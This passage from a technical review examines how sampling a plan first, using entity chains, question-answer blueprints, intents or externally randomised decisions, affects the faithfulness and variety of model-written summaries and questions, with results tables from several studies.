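In the Clegg story, the filter didn't prevent the false claim that David Cameron invited cameras into the Lib Dem leader's kitchen. For that sentence, the filtered chain contained only "David Cameron" and "Lib", which are both in the article. A chain doesn't record who did what to whom, so the decoder generated the connection itself, incorrectly.

In this case the filter arguably made things worse. Any reader would have noticed that the name "Lib Demaceae" was nonsense, but only someone who knew the article would spot the mistake in the filtered sentence.

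Errors like this are common. Maynez and colleagues found misused material from the article in 17% to 20% of the XSum summaries that models wrote, against 7.4% of the references, so the models were not simply imitating the references. In Tang and colleagues' data, such errors made up about 30% of all errors on XSum and about half on CNN/DailyMail. An entity filter mostly targets the other errors, where the summary adds something new, and it can catch only additions that appear as entities in the chain.

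### Questions about a passage

Narayan and colleagues also tried the method on question generation, using SQuAD. The model receives a passage and an answer, and has to write a question that fits the answer. They scored the questions with BLEU-4, the overlap with the human-written question in sequences of up to four words:

| Method | Self-BLEU | BLEU-4 | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search with FROST | – | 21.04 | – |
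| Nucleus sampling with PEGASUS | 30.64 | 12.05 | 24.72 |
| Nucleus sampling with FROST | 25.50 | 10.64 | 22.49 |
| Composition sampling | 61.68 | 17.16 | 27.04 |
| Composition sampling with filter | 74.89 | 18.77 | 26.60 |

Composition sampling produces questions much closer to the human ones than nucleus sampling does, but they are far more similar to one another. The best-of-five column is the most encouraging, because composition sampling still produced the better match despite its lower variety. Results were much the same on a different split of the dataset.

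The paper also lists several earlier methods for generating varied questions. The closest in variety, from Cho and colleagues in 2019, had a Self-BLEU of 59.82. It scored 15.67 in BLEU-4 and 22.45 for the best of five, so composition sampling did better at about the same level of variety. However, those figures come from another paper with different underlying models, and the choice of model matters a great deal on this task. With ordinary single-output decoding, the systems in the comparison ranged from 13.27 to 22.17, so some of composition sampling's lead may come from FROST.

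Narayan and colleagues give two reasons for the low variety. SQuAD questions mostly reuse the wording of the passage, and fixing the answer leaves little room for different questions. In their example, the passage is about the Premier of Victoria and the answer is "most seats". One question from nucleus sampling is "how is the Premier of Victoria Geometry of the Legislative Assembly?" Composition sampling avoids such nonsense, but four of its five questions are slightly different wordings of what the Premier or the Premier's party has in the Legislative Assembly. The other is about what the Premier has "in his political party or coalition", which "most seats" doesn't answer.

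BLEU can't detect this kind of failure, since a question can share most of its words with the human one and still not fit the answer. It can also give a low score to a good question that uses different words. Narayan and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the questions or check whether a question-answering model would give the intended answer to each one. The results show that composition sampling produces questions closer in wording to the human ones, but they don't show how many of them a teacher could use.

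## Does sampling a plan first help with other plans and larger models?

Later studies have mostly measured either faithfulness or variety, but not both. In summarization, researchers have tested whether a more detailed plan makes a single summary more faithful. With large language models, they have tested whether random plans make the outputs more varied. The results are encouraging in both areas.

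### Questions instead of names

An entity chain doesn't record who did what, so a chain of correct names could still lead to the false sentence about David Cameron and the Lib Dem leader's kitchen. *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, 2022) replaced the names with a list of questions and answers, called a blueprint.

One of their examples is a text about the Shelby Mustang, which Shelby American built from 1965 to 1968 and Ford built from 1969 to 1970. An entity chain would list the two companies and the four years without showing which company built the car in which years. The blueprint pairs the question of who built the car from 1969 to 1970 with the answer "Ford".

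A program builds the blueprints for the training data. It generates a question for every name and noun phrase in the reference summary, then discards any question that a second model answers differently, keeps at most one for each claim in the text, and removes those that overlap. For the Mustang text, this reduces 18 questions to four.

Narayan and colleagues trained several versions of LongT5, a Google model for long inputs, with 3 billion parameters. One version writes the full blueprint and then the summary. Another plans and writes one sentence at a time. A third has only the answers in its plan, which makes it the closest to FROST. The table gives the percentage of summary sentences that an entailment classifier accepted as supported by the input:

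| Plan | Answers to search queries | Wikipedia introductions | TV episode summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 56.1 | 8.4 |
| Answers only | 83.4 | 52.1 | 9.6 |
| Full blueprint first | 83.6 | 60.6 | 8.5 |
| Blueprint sentence by sentence | 84.8 | 64.4 | 20.8 |

Planning sentence by sentence did best on all three datasets. The questions mattered most for the Wikipedia introductions, where a plan with only the answers did worse than no plan. For the TV episodes, writing the full blueprint first hardly helped, probably because the model could write only 512 tokens, while a reference summary and its blueprint averaged 598 words.

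Summaries of an episode of the crime series *CSI* show what the questions can add. The answers-only model wrote that the investigation "leads to Jackpot's pretzels as the killer". Jackpot's Pretzels is a restaurant, so the model put a real name in the wrong role, as in the Cameron error. The sentence-by-sentence model correctly wrote that the dead man had been eating there.

Blueprints also allow a stricter filter than entity chains do, because a program can delete the pairs that the input doesn't answer. On the Wikipedia introductions, this filter raised the full-blueprint model's score from 60.6 to 64.4 and the sentence-by-sentence model's from 64.4 to 66.6. As with the entity filter, the summaries became less similar to the references.

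The evidence for these gains comes from the classifier. Human judges compared the summaries with the references for informativeness and fluency, but didn't rate how faithful the summaries were to the input. For the search queries, the judges ranked the model without a plan best 49% of the time and the sentence-by-sentence model best 30% of the time. For the TV episodes, the two models did about equally well.

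The judges did confirm that the text follows the plan, which is necessary for different plans to produce different texts. The sentence-by-sentence summaries omitted 3% to 12% of the pairs in their blueprints, depending on the dataset, and contradicted about 3%.

Narayan and colleagues used beam search throughout and produced one summary per input, so they didn't test randomly sampled blueprints. Blueprints are also less suited to sampling than entity chains. For the search queries, the average reference summary has 114 words and its blueprint has 159. Sampling the blueprint would therefore take more random draws than sampling the summary itself, and one of the main reasons for sampling a plan was to make fewer draws.

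*Text-Blueprint* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023) lets a person choose the plan instead, on a web page where users tick the question-answer pairs they want and get a new summary. For the query "Why is the sky blue?", one selection gives a summary about blue skies only, and another adds orange sunsets. The first pair in that plan was wrong, but its answer appears in the source documents, so a simple filter would probably have kept it, whereas a user could untick it. Huot and colleagues didn't measure how varied or faithful the resulting summaries were.

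### Random plans in large language models

In *Intent Factored Generation*, Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for large language models that closely resembles composition sampling. The model first samples an "intent", a few keywords or a short summary of what it will write, and then samples the response. It can learn to do this from a few examples in the prompt or from further training. They don't cite the 2022 paper, and instead compare their method with earlier systems that write keywords before the full text.

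The two steps use different temperatures. Temperature (T) controls how random sampling is by raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. For example, if two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these become 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2, and 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the model always takes the most probable token.

Ahmed and colleagues sample the intent at a higher temperature to vary the ideas, and the response at a lower temperature to keep it coherent. Composition sampling removes randomness from the second step entirely by using beam search.

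Their clearest test used 182 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and a 32-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder. The intents were comments in the code, one for every one to three lines, so the model alternated between planning and writing code. On a separate set of problems, the best temperatures were 0.73 for the comments and 0.60 for the code, compared with 0.52 for ordinary sampling.

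| Method | Solved in one try | In five tries | In ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 34 | 45 | 48 |
| Intents, equal temperatures | 31 | 47 | 52 |
| Intents, separate temperatures | 30 | 50 | 55 |

With intents, a single program was slightly less likely to work, but a set of ten was more likely to include one that did. Four of the seven extra problems solved came from writing intents, and the other three from the separate temperatures. Differences this small could be chance, and the results have no error bars. On MATH, a set of competition problems, intents helped but separate temperatures made no difference.

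Generating ten programs is useful because tests can show which one works. Ahmed and colleagues note that on reasoning tasks their method helps only when the answers can be checked reliably. Summaries have no such test, so an editor with ten summaries would have to compare each one with the article.

In the experiment closest to summarization, a model wrote 15 reader comments on each of 100 news articles. When the model sampled an intent first, the comments were more coherent than ordinary samples at high levels of variety. But a reader's comment doesn't have to be faithful to the article, and the automatic coherence score doesn't measure faithfulness.

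### When the model's probabilities narrow

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Gacha Decoding* that whenever a model samples its own plans, the plans can only be as varied as the model's token probabilities allow. Training that makes models more capable tends to concentrate those probabilities on a few tokens, so the plans become more alike.

Composition sampling has the same weakness. If the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.95 at every step of the chain, all five rounds produce the same summary.

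Geng and colleagues tested Intent Factored Generation on newer models and measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly a count of different responses. It ranges from 1 for a set of identical responses to n for a set of n completely different ones. They counted only responses that reached 95% of the average quality of ordinary samples for the same prompt. With GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, sampling an intent first raised the score for chat from 2.62 to 3.42 but lowered it for stories from 6.26 to 5.94.

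Their own method, Gacha Decoding, gets its randomness from outside the model. For a chat response, it works like this:

1. The model names four decisions that will shape the response, without making them. For a story, one of these might be the setting.
2. It lists at least 24 options for the first decision.
3. A random number generator picks one, with equal chances for each.
4. The model lists options for the next decision that fit the choices so far, the generator picks again, and so on.
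5. The model lists eight overall approaches, the generator picks one, and the model writes the response.

With 24 options for each decision, there are 24⁴ × 8 (about 2.7 million) possible paths, although many would lead to similar responses. The model only has to write a list of different options, so its probabilities don't need to be spread out. More capable models are better at writing such lists.

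To see which parts of the method matter, Geng and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the chat results for Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, with 128 responses per prompt:

| Version | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 10.61 |
| Each decision made without considering the others | 7.96 |
| Model lists complete plans, generator picks one | 7.61 |
| Model makes each decision directly, without a list | 5.73 |
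| Model lists the options and picks one itself | 5.34 |

Listing the options didn't help when the model also picked one, because it tended to choose from the middle of the list. With outside randomness, the method works even if the model always takes its most probable token. For GPT-OSS, doing so lowered the chat score only from 10.08 to 9.62.

The extra variety can reduce quality. In a larger run with Opus 4.8, a language model judged 95% of ordinary chat responses valid, but only 80% of those from Gacha Decoding. For stories, however, average quality rose from 15.2 to 17.3 out of 20.

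None of these tasks has a source document that must support everything in the output. Image generation comes closest, because the model expands a user's short request into a detailed description and the picture must still match the request. Gacha Decoding lowered the average match in that task from 0.88 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike a faithful summary, though, the description can add any details that fit the request.

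Picking options with equal chances would be riskier in summarization. In the Walsall story, a model could list 24 plausible first names for Leahy, and the article supports none of them. Ordinary sampling at least draws improbable names less often. A summarizer using this method would have to check each option against the document before the draw, much as the entity filter checks names after it. Narrow probabilities are sometimes appropriate, since every summary should use the same name if the document gives only one.

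### Do current models still need this protection?

Composition sampling uses beam search for the text because random sampling made the 2022 models' output much less faithful. Randomness seems to do less harm now. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources ranged from Chinese novels to European Union laws. On average, human raters found the human summaries more faithful and more informative than any model's. They found the GPT-5.4 and Claude summaries more coherent than the human ones.

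Liu and colleagues also varied the temperature for 120 of the documents. The human summary beat the models on faithfulness 68% of the time at temperature 0, and 69% of the time at both 0.3 and 0.7. The rate barely changed, which suggests that sampling at higher temperatures did not cause many new errors.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A win rate against human writers is an indirect measure, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 is less random than the plain nucleus sampling of 2022. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure how much sampled summaries of the same document differed. If the models' probabilities are as concentrated as Geng and colleagues describe, the sampled summaries may have stayed faithful because they were nearly the same as those at temperature 0.

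The evidence on planning is mixed. In another test on the same 120 documents, the models first listed the three to five most important claims with their supporting evidence, then wrote the summary from that list. The human win rate fell from 68% to 65% for faithfulness and from 71% to 66% for informativeness, so the list may have helped a little.

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, found no such benefit. They tried eight prompting strategies with GPT-4.1 on 100 documents from each of eight datasets. In one strategy, the model first planned the summary's goal, style and main information. In another, it wrote questions about the document, answered them, and used the pairs to write the summary, much like a blueprint but without special training. Both scored about 60 to 62 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness. Simply asking for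 a summary scored above the average for all the systems.

Planning and a related strategy, first summarizing a document piece by piece, also produced the summaries that departed most from the source's wording. These summaries scored lowest on SummaC, another automatic measure. Reworded text may be harder to verify automatically, so the scores could be too low.

Plans may have helped LongT5 more because it had learned to write and follow them from thousands of examples, whereas GPT-4.1 only had instructions. Or a stronger model may already choose its content well without a written plan.

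Some models reason at length before they answer, which is a kind of planning. One such model, GPT-5, had the best average faithfulness scores in Yuan and Zhang's comparison, and human raters also put it first among the five systems they judged. But GPT-5 became less faithful when it reasoned more. The effect of more reasoning on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash varied. On scientific papers, its AlignScore rose from 0.88 with no reasoning to 0.98 with a small amount, then fell to 0.75 with a large amount.
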